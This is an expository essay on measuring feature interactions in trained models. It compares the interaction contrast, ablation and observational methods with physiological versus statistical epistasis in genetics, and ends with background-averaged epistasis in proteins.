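# Interventional and observational detection of feature interactions in trained models

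## Features, interactions and the two ways of looking for them

Two features of a trained model interact when the effect of one on the model's output depends on the state of the other. For example, a spam filter might allow messages that contain only "free" or only "prize" but block a message that contains both. Researchers look for such pairs because a list of single effects predicts a model's behaviour only where the effects add together. They can run the model on data and record its internal activity, or they can change something inside it and measure how the output changes. The two approaches sometimes give different results for the same pair, often because the researchers define "interaction" differently.

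### The units

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), passes lists of numbers called activations through a stack of layers, and produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The model then converts the logits into probabilities. For a yes-or-no output with probability p, "logit" also means the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)).

A feature is any unit of a model's activity that a researcher treats as one variable, such as an input token, a neuron or a latent of a sparse autoencoder. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) uses the word more narrowly, for an interpretable property that the network encodes. A neuron is a hidden unit in one of the model's feed-forward layers, and its activation is one number. A component is a part of the network that a researcher can switch off or replace as a whole. The usual example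 is an attention head, which moves information from one position in the text to another.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained on the activations of the model being studied. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of numbers, called latents, nearly all of which are zero. Its decoder approximately rebuilds the activation by adding up one fixed direction for each nonzero latent. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (Song, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used an SAE with 16,384 latents for one layer of the model Gemma-2-9B.

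Researchers disagree about which unit is the right one. SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread this kind of evidence. He estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (positive and negative activations, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the output. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

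Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) supported his view with a measurement in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they silenced the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in one model, its loss (how far off its predictions are) rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the blogger inneratom-ai (2026) then measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. This growth is especially a problem when searching for interactions, because 14,000 neurons make about 98 million pairs and 286,000 make about 41 billion.

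How much interaction a study finds also depends partly on how it divides the activations into units. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) took the 16 most active latents on each prompt, kept or removed subsets of them, and measured the share of the variation in output that the latents' individual effects did not explain. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median share was about 2%. It rose to about 12% when they randomly rotated the 16 directions within the same space. The learned latents had the lower share in all 18 comparisons.

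### The interaction contrast

Let each of two features be on (1) or off (0), hold everything else fixed, and write f(a, b) for the output when the features are in states a and b. The interaction contrast is

I = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

The quantity I can be regrouped as [f(1,1) − f(0,1)] − [f(1,0) − f(0,0)], which is the effect of switching on the first feature while the second is on, minus the same effect while the second is off. If the second feature doesn't change the first one's effect, I is zero.

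Four simple rules show the range. XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one feature is on. The main effect in the last column is the change in output from switching on one feature, averaged over the other feature being off and on.

| Rule | f(0,0) | f(1,0) | f(0,1) | f(1,1) | I | Main effect of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
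| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

AND and OR have the same main effects, and only the sign of I distinguishes them. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, calls OR pairs redundant and AND pairs conjunctive. These labels fit because under OR the second feature adds nothing once the first is present, and under AND neither feature has an effect alone. XOR has zero main effects. *Functional Information Decomposition* (2025) expresses the same fact in bits. If the four input combinations are equally common, neither input alone carries any information about the output, but the two together carry one bit. A search that begins by shortlisting features with strong single effects will therefore discard any XOR pair.

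Real models do depart from the Sum row. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained pairs of steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Each vector steered well for its own task, but their sum steered for a completely unrelated one. Hewitt set out to make such vectors, so the result shows that strong interactions are possible, but not how common they are. Ma and colleagues found milder departures among naturally active SAE latents. The unexplained share was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, but small in many of them.

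The formula is much older than its use on neural networks. Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2016), in *The Context-Dependence of Mutations*, write it for two mutations. The name "interaction contrast" comes from epidemiology, where *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* applies it to two risk factors for a disease. Poelwijk and colleagues warn that one has to state what independence would look like before measuring a departure from it, which also applies to neural networks. The contrast defines independence as effects that add. Whether effects add depends on the scale of f, as *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) shows for probabilities and log-odds, and on the background, the state in which everything else was held.

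### The sign under ablation

People who intervene on a model usually start with both features on and then remove them. The standard tool is ablation, which replaces a feature's or component's activity with zero, its mean, or a value from another input. They then report the results as damage, which can flip the sign of I.

Suppose f is a score that ought to be high, such as the logit of the correct answer, and that ablation puts a feature in its off state. Removing the first feature does damage f(1,1) − f(0,1), removing the second does f(1,1) − f(1,0), and removing both does f(1,1) − f(0,0). Subtract the two single damages from the joint damage and the result is f(1,0) + f(0,1) − f(1,1) − f(0,0), which is −I. If f is a loss, damage is a rise and every difference changes sign, so the same subtraction gives +I. (The I in that case is the contrast of the loss. If the loss is simply the score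 with a minus sign, the excess damage is the same number either way.)

Under AND, ablating either feature alone causes 1 unit of damage, and ablating both also causes 1, which is less than the sum of the damage from the two single ablations. Under OR, ablating either feature alone causes no damage, but ablating both causes 1 unit, which is more than the sum. Joint damage above the sum therefore indicates that the features can substitute for each other.

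*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with whole attention heads. The small language model GPT-2 completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three heads are mainly responsible for writing that name. The logit of the right name is normally 2.57 higher than that of the wrong one. Ablating the three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate, a process known as self-repair. Ablating the three and the eight together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. For a pair, Gong and colleagues define non-additivity as the joint drop in logits minus the single drops, so their positive values correspond to negative I.

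Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, ablated SAE features three at a time in Geneformer, a model trained on the gene activity of single cells. For features from the same biological pathway, the joint effect on later features averaged 59% of the sum of the individual effects and was smaller than that sum in 94% of instances. Kendiukhov concludes that the features are redundant and that the model has no gates that need several of them at once.

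The second half of that claim does not follow from the arithmetic. If a gate needs all three features, removing any one of them eliminates its whole output, so the joint damage is a third of the sum of the individual damages. Wherever ablation lowers the later feature, such gates would make the joint damage smaller than the sum. Overlapping effects, or a floor below which the later feature cannot fall, would do the same. Pure backups would make the joint damage larger than the sum, as they do in GPT-2.

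### Watching and intervening

The four numbers in the contrast can come from observation or experiment. An epidemiologist may compare people who were exposed to a risk with people who were not. In a factorial trial, the investigators assign the treatments, and *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* uses the same four terms for the response rates. Interpretability methods divide the same way, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka build this distinction into their taxonomy.

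In observational detection, researchers run the model on data without intervening on it. To measure co-activation, they count how often two features are active on the same input and compare that with chance. They can also train a probe, a small model that predicts some property from another model's activations, and check whether it predicts better from two features in combination than from their separate contributions. A regression with a product term fits the output as a weighted sum of the features and their product, and the weight on the product estimates the interaction.

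In interventional detection, the researcher changes the model's state or its input. To test a pair of features by ablation, the researcher removes each feature alone and then both together. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. A Shapley interaction index requires a value function, which gives an output for each subset of features treated as present. The index is a weighted average of the pair's contrast over all subsets of the other features.

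Gradients are a borderline case between observation and intervention. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka classify them as observational because computing one changes nothing. But a gradient describes how the output would respond to a small edit, and *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) counts it as information that records of activations and outputs do not contain.

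### Three questions under one name

Asking whether two features interact can mean asking whether they occur together, whether their combination accounts for variation in the output on the data, or whether the model combines them in its computation. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

Features for salt and pepper will occur together in recipes, but a model may simply add their effects, in which case the interaction I is zero.

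Suppose a model computes AND on two features that never appear in the same input. Its output on the data is always 0, so there is no variation to explain. Switching both features on would still reveal the interaction, with I equal to 1.

In the remaining case, the output depends only on a third feature, which is on in the data exactly when two others are both on. Even when those two are statistically independent, a regression on them and their product will fit perfectly and give the product a weight of 1, though switching them on or off does not change the output. Geneticists would call this statistical epistasis without physiological epistasis.

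Guo and colleagues proved a general version of the AND case for single edits. Two models can agree on every activation that the data produce, and so have identical observational scores, but respond differently to a push in a direction along which those activations never vary. Observational methods also mispredict the effects of interventions in practice. Across four pairings of a model with an SAE, a linear probe correctly predicted the direction of a single latent's ablation effect in 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for gradients.

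Intervening does not by itself answer the question about computation. Gong and colleagues show that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can match in their activations, gradients and even single-ablation effects, and differ only after the primary heads are removed. The OR row of the table is a simpler example of the same problem. When both features start on, ablating either one alone leaves the output at 1, so f(0,0) is needed to identify the rule.

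Researchers who intervene on a model need not ask that question either. Ma and colleagues, for example, change the model's state but report a share of variance, which measures variation across the subsets they chose to draw.

Whether a result counts as a false positive or a miss depends on the question being asked. If a regression flags a pair of features that stands in for a third, the result correctly describes variation in the data but is wrong as a claim about the model's computation. An ablation test that doesn't flag salt and pepper is correct about computation, but someone who wanted a list of co-occurring features would count it as a miss.

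## Physiological and statistical epistasis in genetics

Geneticists call an interaction between genes epistasis, but for about a century they have used the word for two different quantities. Physiological epistasis depends only on the trait values of particular genotypes (combinations of gene variants). Statistical epistasis describes a population and also depends on how common each genotype is. Geneticists can therefore agree on what every gene does and still disagree about how much the genes interact.

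### Masking and deviation

Phillips (1998), in *The Language of Gene Interaction*, traces the word "epistasis" to William Bateson, who introduced it around 1908 for crosses in which one gene hides the effect of another. Coat colour in mice is a standard example. A mouse carries two copies of each gene, and the copies come in variants called alleles. At the agouti locus (the gene's place in the genome), one copy of allele A is enough to give banded hairs, while mice with two copies of a (aa) are dark. At the extension locus, ee mice are yellow whichever agouti alleles they carry.

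Suppose a breeder crosses two AaEe mice. Each pup has a 3/4 chance of inheriting at least one A and, independently, a 3/4 chance of inheriting at least one E, which gives four genotype classes in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Pups without an E are yellow whether or not they have an A, so two of the classes look the same, and the expected ratio of banded to yellow to dark pups is 9:4:3. Bateson called the masking gene epistatic, from the Greek for "standing upon".

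In 1918, Ronald Fisher wanted to show that the inheritance of discrete genes could produce traits that vary continuously, such as height. He added up the effects of the separate loci and called any deviation from this sum "epistacy". This is a much broader idea than Bateson's, because masking is only one of many ways to deviate from a sum. Some population geneticists later measured the deviation from a product instead. Fisher also estimated each gene's effect within a population, so both the sum and the deviation depend on which genotypes are common there.

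"Epistacy" soon became "epistasis", which then had two meanings. Phillips worried that two articles might discuss epistasis between the same two loci, mean different things by it and reach opposite conclusions. He suggested that statistical geneticists say "gene interaction" instead.

### Fixed backgrounds and population averages

In 1995 Cheverud and Routman proposed physiological epistasis, a measure that does not depend on genotype frequencies. The trait values of the nine genotypes at two loci form a 3×3 grid. Without epistasis, a genotype's value would equal its row average plus its column average minus the average of the whole grid, with all averages unweighted. Its physiological epistasis is its actual value minus that prediction.

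If two features are each either on or off, the deviation is I/4 when both are on or both are off, and −I/4 when only one is on, where I is the interaction contrast.

Fisher's approach weights the averages by how common the genotypes are. If the two features are on independently, with probabilities p and q, the deviation for "both on" becomes I(1−p)(1−q). It's still zero when I is zero, but otherwise its size depends on the population as well as the genes.

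Geneticists now often distinguish three meanings of "epistasis". Functional epistasis means that the gene products themselves interact, for instance because two proteins bind to each other. Compositional epistasis means that the effect of swapping an allele at one locus depends on the allele at another, with the rest of the genotype fixed. Statistical epistasis is the average deviation from additivity across all the genetic backgrounds in a population. Authors don't use these labels consistently. *Why Epistasis Is Important for Selection and Adaptation* (Hansen 2013) uses "functional" for any dependence of a gene's effect on its genetic background, which others would call compositional or physiological.

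Fixing the genetic background removes the need to average over a population, but a follower of Fisher can reply that a fixed background is itself an arbitrary population, one in which a single allele has frequency 1 at every other locus. Phillips similarly argues that physiological epistasis is still a statistical abstraction, limited to the genotypes under study and no closer to the mechanism than Fisher's averages. *How To Perform Meaningful Estimates of Genetic Effects* (2008) used data from a real cross to show that changing the reference genotype can change the size, and even the sign, of gene effects.

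This reply doesn't make a contrast at a stated background wrong. It does mean that "these two genes interact" is an incomplete claim until someone names the background or the population. Cheverud and Routman's measure needs the same care, because plain averages amount to giving every genotype equal weight. (Given the value of every genotype, one can convert one kind of epistasis into the other.)

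### How interacting genes can leave mostly additive variance

The choice of measure matters most when geneticists divide up the genetic variance of a trait, V_G. The additive variance, V_A, is the part that a linear fit on the number of copies of each allele explains. The rest is dominance variance (from interaction between the two copies at one locus) and epistatic variance.

*Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* (Hill, Goddard and Visscher, 2008) examines why additive variance typically accounts for more than half of the genetic variance in real populations, and often for nearly all of it, even though genes work in pathways and networks and so interactions ought to be common.

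Some of Hill and colleagues' evidence comes from twins. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if inheritance is purely additive, the correlation between identical twins is twice that between fraternal twins. Non-additive effects raise this ratio above two. Across 86 traits in Australian twins, the average correlation was 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins. A shared home environment lowers the ratio and could hide some interaction, though they think it unlikely that the two effects would cancel exactly.

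They then show that even strong interaction could produce this pattern. In their additive-by-additive model, two loci determine a trait as follows.

| | CC | Cc | cc |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB | 2a | a | 0 |
| Bb | a | a | a |
| bb | 0 | a | 2a |

Each copy of B adds *a* to the trait in CC animals, subtracts *a* in cc animals, and does nothing in Cc animals. The direction of its effect depends entirely on the other locus, much as in the XOR rule.

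Let B have frequency p and C frequency q, with the two loci independent. The population mean is

M = 2a[pq + (1−p)(1−q)].

The average effect of replacing one b with B is half the slope of M with respect to p, which is a(2q−1). The additive variance from this locus is 2p(1−p) times the square of that effect, and the other locus contributes in the same way. Write H_p = 2p(1−p) for the share of animals with one B and one b, and H_q for the same share at the other locus. Then

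V_A = a²(H_p + H_q − 4H_pH_q),

V_AA = a²H_pH_q,

V_A/V_G = 1 − H_pH_q/(H_p + H_q − 3H_pH_q).

V_AA, the additive-by-additive variance, is the only other component in this model. With equal frequencies at the two loci, the formulas give these values.

| Frequency of B and of C | V_A (in units of a²) | V_AA (in units of a²) | Additive share of V_G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.230 | 0.032 | 0.88 |
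| 0.2 | 0.230 | 0.102 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.134 | 0.176 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 0.038 | 0.230 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |

The genes act the same way in every row. At a frequency of 0.5, B raises the trait as often as it lowers it, so its average effect is zero and all the variance is epistatic. At 0.1, 81% of animals are cc, 18% are Cc and only 1% are CC, so B nearly always lowers the trait or has no effect, and its average effect is −0.8a. A fit that assigns B a single negative effect is then roughly right for the population but has the wrong sign for every CC animal.

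Whether this happens in nature depends on how common such lopsided frequencies are. Under mutation and random drift, without selection, most alleles are either rare or nearly universal. Hill and colleagues average over this U-shaped distribution and get an additive share of 0.87 for a population of 100 and 0.92 for one of 1,000, compared with 2/3 if all frequencies are equally likely. They also reanalysed published cases they had picked for extreme interactions. In one, the additive share was 5% at a frequency of one half and 78% under the U-shaped distribution for a population of 1,000.

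There are exceptions. If a trait changes only in animals with two recessive copies at each of 100 loci, almost none of the variance is additive under any of these distributions. Hill and colleagues answer that such a model cannot explain why relatives resemble each other.

They also looked for a direct test, which requires populations with different allele frequencies. In maize, the additive share averaged 0.57 in open-pollinated populations and 0.50 in crosses where every allele frequency is one half, a result they call inconclusive. Their theory explains how a lot of interaction could have little visible effect on the variance, but the maize data don't show how much interaction there is.

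### Can variance shares reveal gene action?

Huang and Mackay (2016), in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*, accept this algebra but object to inferring from a small epistatic variance that gene interactions are unimportant. The standard method fits allele counts first, which attributes as much of the variance as possible to additive effects, and epistatic variance is what remains at the end.

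To show how much depends on this order, they fitted other effects first. One coding treats the allele as dominant, so animals with one or two copies count as identical. Another scores each genotype −1, 0 or 1 and multiplies the scores at two loci to describe the pair. Each coding captured a large part of the genetic variance when fitted first, even in simulations where the genes were purely additive.

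Huang and Mackay repeated the exercise on the heights of 5,497 unrelated people. For the dominance coding they assumed that the rarer allele is always recessive, and for the interaction coding they paired genetic variants at random. Both codings gave higher point estimates of the variance explained than allele counts did. If a large V_A meant that interactions don't matter, these results would mean that additive effects don't matter either, and Huang and Mackay reject both conclusions.

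Random pairs of loci can predict height because the product of two scores can act as a proxy for a single-locus effect. The product is correlated with the first score whenever the average of the second isn't zero, which is the case at any allele frequency other than one half. In the model of Hill and colleagues, a single-locus effect acts as a proxy for an interaction. Both substitutions depend on allele frequencies other than one half. When two independent loci are both at one half, their product is uncorrelated with either score.

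Hansen adds that epistatic variance doesn't show the sign of the interaction. It depends on squared interaction coefficients, so genes that strengthen each other's effects can produce the same variance as genes that weaken each other's effects. Yet the first pattern speeds up the response to selection, while the second slows it down. He also faults Hill and colleagues for treating results about statistical epistasis as results about epistasis in general. This seems a little harsh, since their article distinguishes gene action from variance in its introduction.

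Each side accepts part of the other's position. Hill and colleagues agree that genes may interact strongly, and their theory is about what follows if they do. Huang and Mackay say that V_A remains the foundation for predicting how relatives resemble each other and how a population responds to selection. They call their own codings useless except as illustrations. They also found that allele counts did best of the three when the coding didn't match the true genetics, probably because counting alleles requires no guess about which allele is dominant or which loci interact.

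Researchers still dispute whether a small epistatic share of variance reveals anything about gene action. Álvarez-Castro (2012), in *Current Applications of Models of Genetic Effects with Interactions Across the Genome*, gives a reason to think it reveals a little. When researchers assign trait values to genotypes at random, they get more epistatic variance than studies of real organisms usually find. The simulations come closer to real data if the alleles at some loci keep the same order of effect in every genetic background. A variance share can thus rule out some kinds of gene action, such as random assignment, although it can't identify the right one.

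However, a large additive share of genetic variance is not evidence against interaction. Epistasis can even produce additive variance, as *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance* (2015) reports for the monkeyflower *Mimulus guttatus*. In *Genotypic Context and Epistasis in Individuals and Populations*, Sackton and Hartl (2016) argue that population studies tend to underestimate how much a gene's effect depends on the rest of the genotype, which is likely to make predictions for individuals less accurate.

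### Evidence from yeast crosses

Geneticists can control allele frequencies in yeast. *Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation* (Bloom, Kotenko and colleagues, 2015) reports a cross between a laboratory strain and a vineyard strain, with 20 growth traits measured in 4,390 of the offspring. The offspring have one copy of each gene, so there is no dominance. Because there are only two parents, each allele has a frequency of about one half, which removes the main mechanism behind the theory of Hill and colleagues.

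Additive effects still explained much more of the variance in a trait than interactions between two loci did, with a median of 43% compared with 9%. In every trait, the interactions explained less than half as much variance as the additive effects. Bloom and colleagues had favoured traits in which they expected more interaction, so 9% may be too high for growth traits in general.

How much we can infer from this about gene action depends on the type of interaction. At a frequency of one half, an XOR pair contributes no additive variance, while AND and OR pairs contribute two parts additive variance to one part interaction variance. In yeast, the ratio of additive to interaction variance is nearly five to one. Separate pairs of these kinds could not produce that ratio alone, so many loci must have nearly additive effects, at least among the alleles of these two strains. Bloom and colleagues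 caution that genes may still interact at the molecular level even when interactions account for a small share of the variance.

A scan of all pairs of loci found 205 significant interactions, and all but 16 involved at least one locus with a significant effect of its own. Pure XOR-like pairs, which a search based on single effects would miss, seem to be rare in this cross.

Cromie, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits*, used more varied parents. They crossed eight strains from different parts of the world over three rounds, so each of the 9,344 final strains could inherit segments from all eight. They then measured growth in ten conditions. All genetic differences together explained 95–99% of the variance in growth (the broad-sense heritability), while additive effects alone explained 38–76% (the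 narrow-sense heritability).

Interactions could explain much of that gap, but those between pairs of loci explained little of it. The researchers took the strongest interaction for each pair of chromosomes in each condition. Of these 1,200 interactions, 687 were significant, and they typically explained about 1.5% of the variance beyond the additive effects. Interactions among more than two loci may explain some of the rest. Lasting differences between strains that are unrelated to gene interaction may also contribute, a problem that Bloom and colleagues had noted in their own earlier estimates.

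A gene's average effect can hide its dependence on other genes. When yeast strains were grown on the sugar galactose, one gene, *GAL3*, explained 42% of the variance in growth. *GAL3* helps to switch on a group of genes that digest galactose. About 9% of the strains had inherited a version of those genes that originally came from another yeast species, and in these strains differences in *GAL3* had no effect. The foreign genes masked *GAL3* in Bateson's sense, apparently because *GAL3* does not control them.

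Cromie and colleagues then fitted one additive model to the whole population. In the 69% of strains with a working *GAL3* and without the foreign genes, it reduced the unexplained variance by 31%, almost as much as a model fitted to that group alone. In the 9% with the foreign genes, it predicted worse than the group's average would, increasing the unexplained variance by 28%, whereas a model fitted to that group alone reduced it by 40%. An additive model can seem accurate overall because it fits the majority of strains.

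An earlier panel of yeast crosses included one parent with the foreign genes and another with a broken *GAL3*. Each cross used only two parents, and none paired these two, so nobody could have seen the interaction in those data.

### What carries over to a trained model

Huang and Mackay end by recommending experiments that edit specific genes in a defined genetic background. Such experiments are easy to run on a trained model. A researcher can put two features into all four combinations on the same input and compute the interaction contrast. The researcher doesn't have to wait for a cross to produce the right combination or average out environmental variation. The contrast measures physiological epistasis for that one background.

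The dependence on frequency carries over as well. Suppose two features are on independently with probabilities p and q, and let d₁ and d₂ be the effects of switching on each feature while the other is off. The variance in the output then splits into

additive: p(1−p)(d₁ + qI)² + q(1−q)(d₂ + pI)²,

interaction: I²p(1−p)q(1−q).

The table gives the additive share for three of the rules from the previous section when both features are equally common.

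| Rule | I | Each on 10% of the time | Each on 50% of the time | Each on 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| OR | −1 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| XOR | −2 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |

I is the same along each row, but the share changes greatly. At 50%, AND and OR have the same share because the interaction variance contains I², which loses the sign of I, as Hansen complained. The shares that Ma and colleagues report for SAE latents could also change if they drew their subsets differently.

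Hill and colleagues' result that genetic variance is mostly additive doesn't carry over so easily to SAE latents, because it assumes that alleles which raise a trait are as likely to be common as rare. SAE latents are nearly always off, so the 10% column is the relevant one, and most latents are active much less often than that. In that column, the variance of an OR pair is almost all additive, while that of an AND pair is mostly interaction. The AND pair is still easy to overlook because its output hardly ever changes, which gives it a total variance of about 0.01, compared with 0.15 for the OR pair.

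In genetics, one of the best reasons for putting additive effects first is that sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of alleles, so breeders need V_A to predict the next generation. This reason also doesn't apply to trained models, whose features aren't reshuffled by reproduction. An additive fit may still be a convenient summary of a model's behaviour on some data, but there is no special reason to credit additive effects with the variance they share with interactions.

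The formulas above assume independence, which is also less justified for models than for genes. Recombination gradually reduces correlations between unlinked genes, but no comparable process separates features that occur together in text. Correlated features can produce false interactions in a regression, as correlated gene variants can.

An allele is a discrete variant that living organisms carry, whereas an activation is a number, so the contrast can change with the value the researcher chooses as "off". Some combinations the researcher creates may also never occur when the model runs normally, and a contrast that depends on them may be irrelevant to what the model does in use.

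The Fisherian objection to fixed backgrounds is stronger for language models than in genetics, because a yeast strain has the same genetic background throughout an experiment, while a model's other activations change with every token. A pair of features might show no interaction on one prompt and a large one on another, much as *GAL3* matters a great deal in most yeast strains and not at all in the others.

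## Choosing the background against which an interaction is measured

A trained model computes the same function on any dataset, but the measured interaction between two of its features can be large on one dataset and negligible on another. One reason is that many measures give rare combinations of features less weight than common ones. Another is that the interaction contrast can change when a third feature changes. Measuring an interaction therefore requires choosing both the backgrounds and their weights.

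### Splitting the variance

The previous section's split of the variance for two on/off features follows from writing the output as

f(x, y) = f(0,0) + ax + by + Ixy,

where x and y are 0 or 1, a and b are the single effects with the other feature off (previously d₁ and d₂), and I is the interaction contrast. Any rule fits this form exactly, because it has four outputs and the formula has four free numbers.

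Suppose the features are on independently, with probabilities p and q. Measure each one from its average by writing u = x − p and v = y − q. Substituting these gives

f = mean + (a + qI)u + (b + pI)v + Iuv.

Since u and v are independent and both average zero, the last three terms are uncorrelated and their variances add. The variance of u is p(1−p), the variance of v is q(1−q), and the variance of uv is the product of the two. So

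additive variance = p(1−p)(a + qI)² + q(1−q)(b + pI)²,

interaction variance = p(1−p)q(1−q)I².

The first feature's effect is a when the second feature is off and a + I when it is on. The second feature is on with probability q, so the coefficient a + qI is the first feature's average effect. The interaction term I therefore appears in the additive variance too. *Gene action, genetic variation, and GWAS* (Hivert, Wray and Visscher, 2021) lists as a persistent misconception the idea that a model of additive effects assumes there are no interactions.

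The table applies the formulas to AND and OR.

| Rule | Each feature on | Additive variance | Interaction variance | Total variance | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 50% of the time | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 33% |
| OR | 50% of the time | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 33% |
| AND | 1% of the time | 0.000002 | 0.000098 | 0.0001 | 98% |
| OR | 1% of the time | 0.0194 | 0.000098 | 0.0195 | 0.5% |

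The size of I is 1 in every row. When p = q, the interaction share simplifies to (1−p)/(1+p) for AND and p/(2−p) for OR.

Two classic examples from plant genetics provide a check. Sweet pea flowers are purple only if the plant has a dominant allele at each of two loci, which is an AND rule. Shepherd's purse has triangular seed capsules if it has a dominant allele at either of two loci, which is an OR rule. If all the alleles have a frequency of one half, 3/4 of plants carry the dominant allele at a given locus, so p = 0.75 and the interaction shares should be 14% and 60%. Hivert and colleagues calculate variance components for interactions between the loci that add up to 0.56 out of 3.93 for the sweet pea and 0.56 out of 0.94 for shepherd's purse, which are the same percentages.

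In the 1% rows, which are the relevant ones for sparse features, AND and OR have the same interaction variance. Their interaction shares differ only because the additive variance is nearly 10,000 times larger for OR. The best additive fits also make errors of the same size. Both features are on in one input out of 10,000, and on that input the fit predicts 0.02 for AND and 1.98 for OR, when the correct output is 1 in both cases. An additive fit can therefore have an error nearly as large as the correct output even when the interaction share is only 0.5%.

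The 98% for AND is misleading in the other direction, because the whole AND pair contributes only about one ten-thousandth of the total variance if the rest of the model's output has a variance of 1. A million tokens would contain only about 100 with both features on, or about one if each feature were on 0.1% of the time. An experimenter who sets the features by hand needs four runs of the model, however rare the features are.

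### One reference state or an average over many

With more than two features, the contrast for a pair can depend on the others. Biochemists who study mutations usually pick one reference protein, the wild type, and compute the contrast for two sites while every other site stays in its wild-type state. Poelwijk and colleagues compare this with background-averaged epistasis, which is the mean of the contrast over all combinations of states at the other sites. For three sites, let y be the measured trait, with subscripts that give the states of sites 3, 2 and 1 in that order. The background-averaged epistasis between sites 1 and 2 is

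½{[(y₁₁₁ − y₁₁₀) − (y₁₀₁ − y₁₀₀)] + [(y₀₁₁ − y₀₁₀) − (y₀₀₁ − y₀₀₀)]}.

The first square bracket is the contrast when site 3 is mutated, and the second is the contrast when it isn't. Evolutionary biologists often use a regression instead. They fit the trait as a weighted sum of single mutations and products of mutations, up to some chosen order, such as pairs.

All of these calculations are versions of the Walsh–Hadamard transform. This is a square matrix H of +1s and −1s that turns the 2ⁿ trait values for n sites into 2ⁿ sums and differences. For two sites, its last row computes y₀₀ − y₀₁ − y₁₀ + y₁₁, which is the interaction contrast. If y is the list of all the trait values, then

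background-averaged terms = VHy,

single-reference terms = VXᵀHy,

truncated regression terms = VXᵀSHy.

V is a set of weights that turns the sums into averages and corrects their signs. Xᵀ converts to the wild-type background, and S sets every term above the chosen order to zero. A researcher who has all 2ⁿ values can convert between background-averaged and single-reference terms without losing information, but truncating with S does lose information.

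Poelwijk and colleagues apply this to a PDZ domain, a part of a protein that binds short stretches of other proteins. Two of the mutations, G330T and H372A, are in the domain, and the third, T-2F, is in the ligand it binds. The trait is the free energy of binding in kcal/mol. A lower number means tighter binding, and independent effects should add.

| Ligand | Neither domain mutation | G330T | H372A | Both | Contrast |
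|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −8.17 | −7.58 | −6.13 | −6.24 | −0.70 |
| T-2F | −5.96 | −7.70 | −7.67 | −8.45 | 0.96 |

The double mutant binds more tightly than the two single effects predict when the ligand is normal, and less tightly when the ligand is mutated. The background average is 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.12, so a researcher who looked only at the average could easily conclude that the mutations don't interact. A regression truncated at pairs also gives 0.13, because its highest-order terms always equal the background averages.

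Poelwijk and colleagues still prefer the average. They argue that a contrast that holds only for one reference protein may be specific to that protein, while an average describes what a mutation does in general. They also point to the three-way term, the difference between the two contrasts in the table. Its value of 1.67 shows that the three sites act as a unit. In a potassium channel with four mutations, averaging reduced the mean size of the pairwise terms from 7.91 to 1.98 and left the four-way term at 19.07, which made the cooperation among all four sites easier to see.

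This defence requires computing the higher-order terms, which is easy with three or four sites but impossible with thousands of SAE latents. A search that stopped at pairs would find 0.13 and miss the higher-order terms.

Unlike statistical epistasis, background averaging gives every combination the same weight, as if each feature were on half the time. *An extension of the Walsh-Hadamard transform to calculate and model epistasis* (Faure, Lehner and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for this approach. In its fitted models with few interaction terms, the background-averaged terms corresponded more often to positions that physically touch. But Poelwijk and colleagues do not recommend a complete average for a whole protein, even if it were measurable, because a typical protein domain has about 150 positions and most combinations of mutations would produce a nonfunctional protein.

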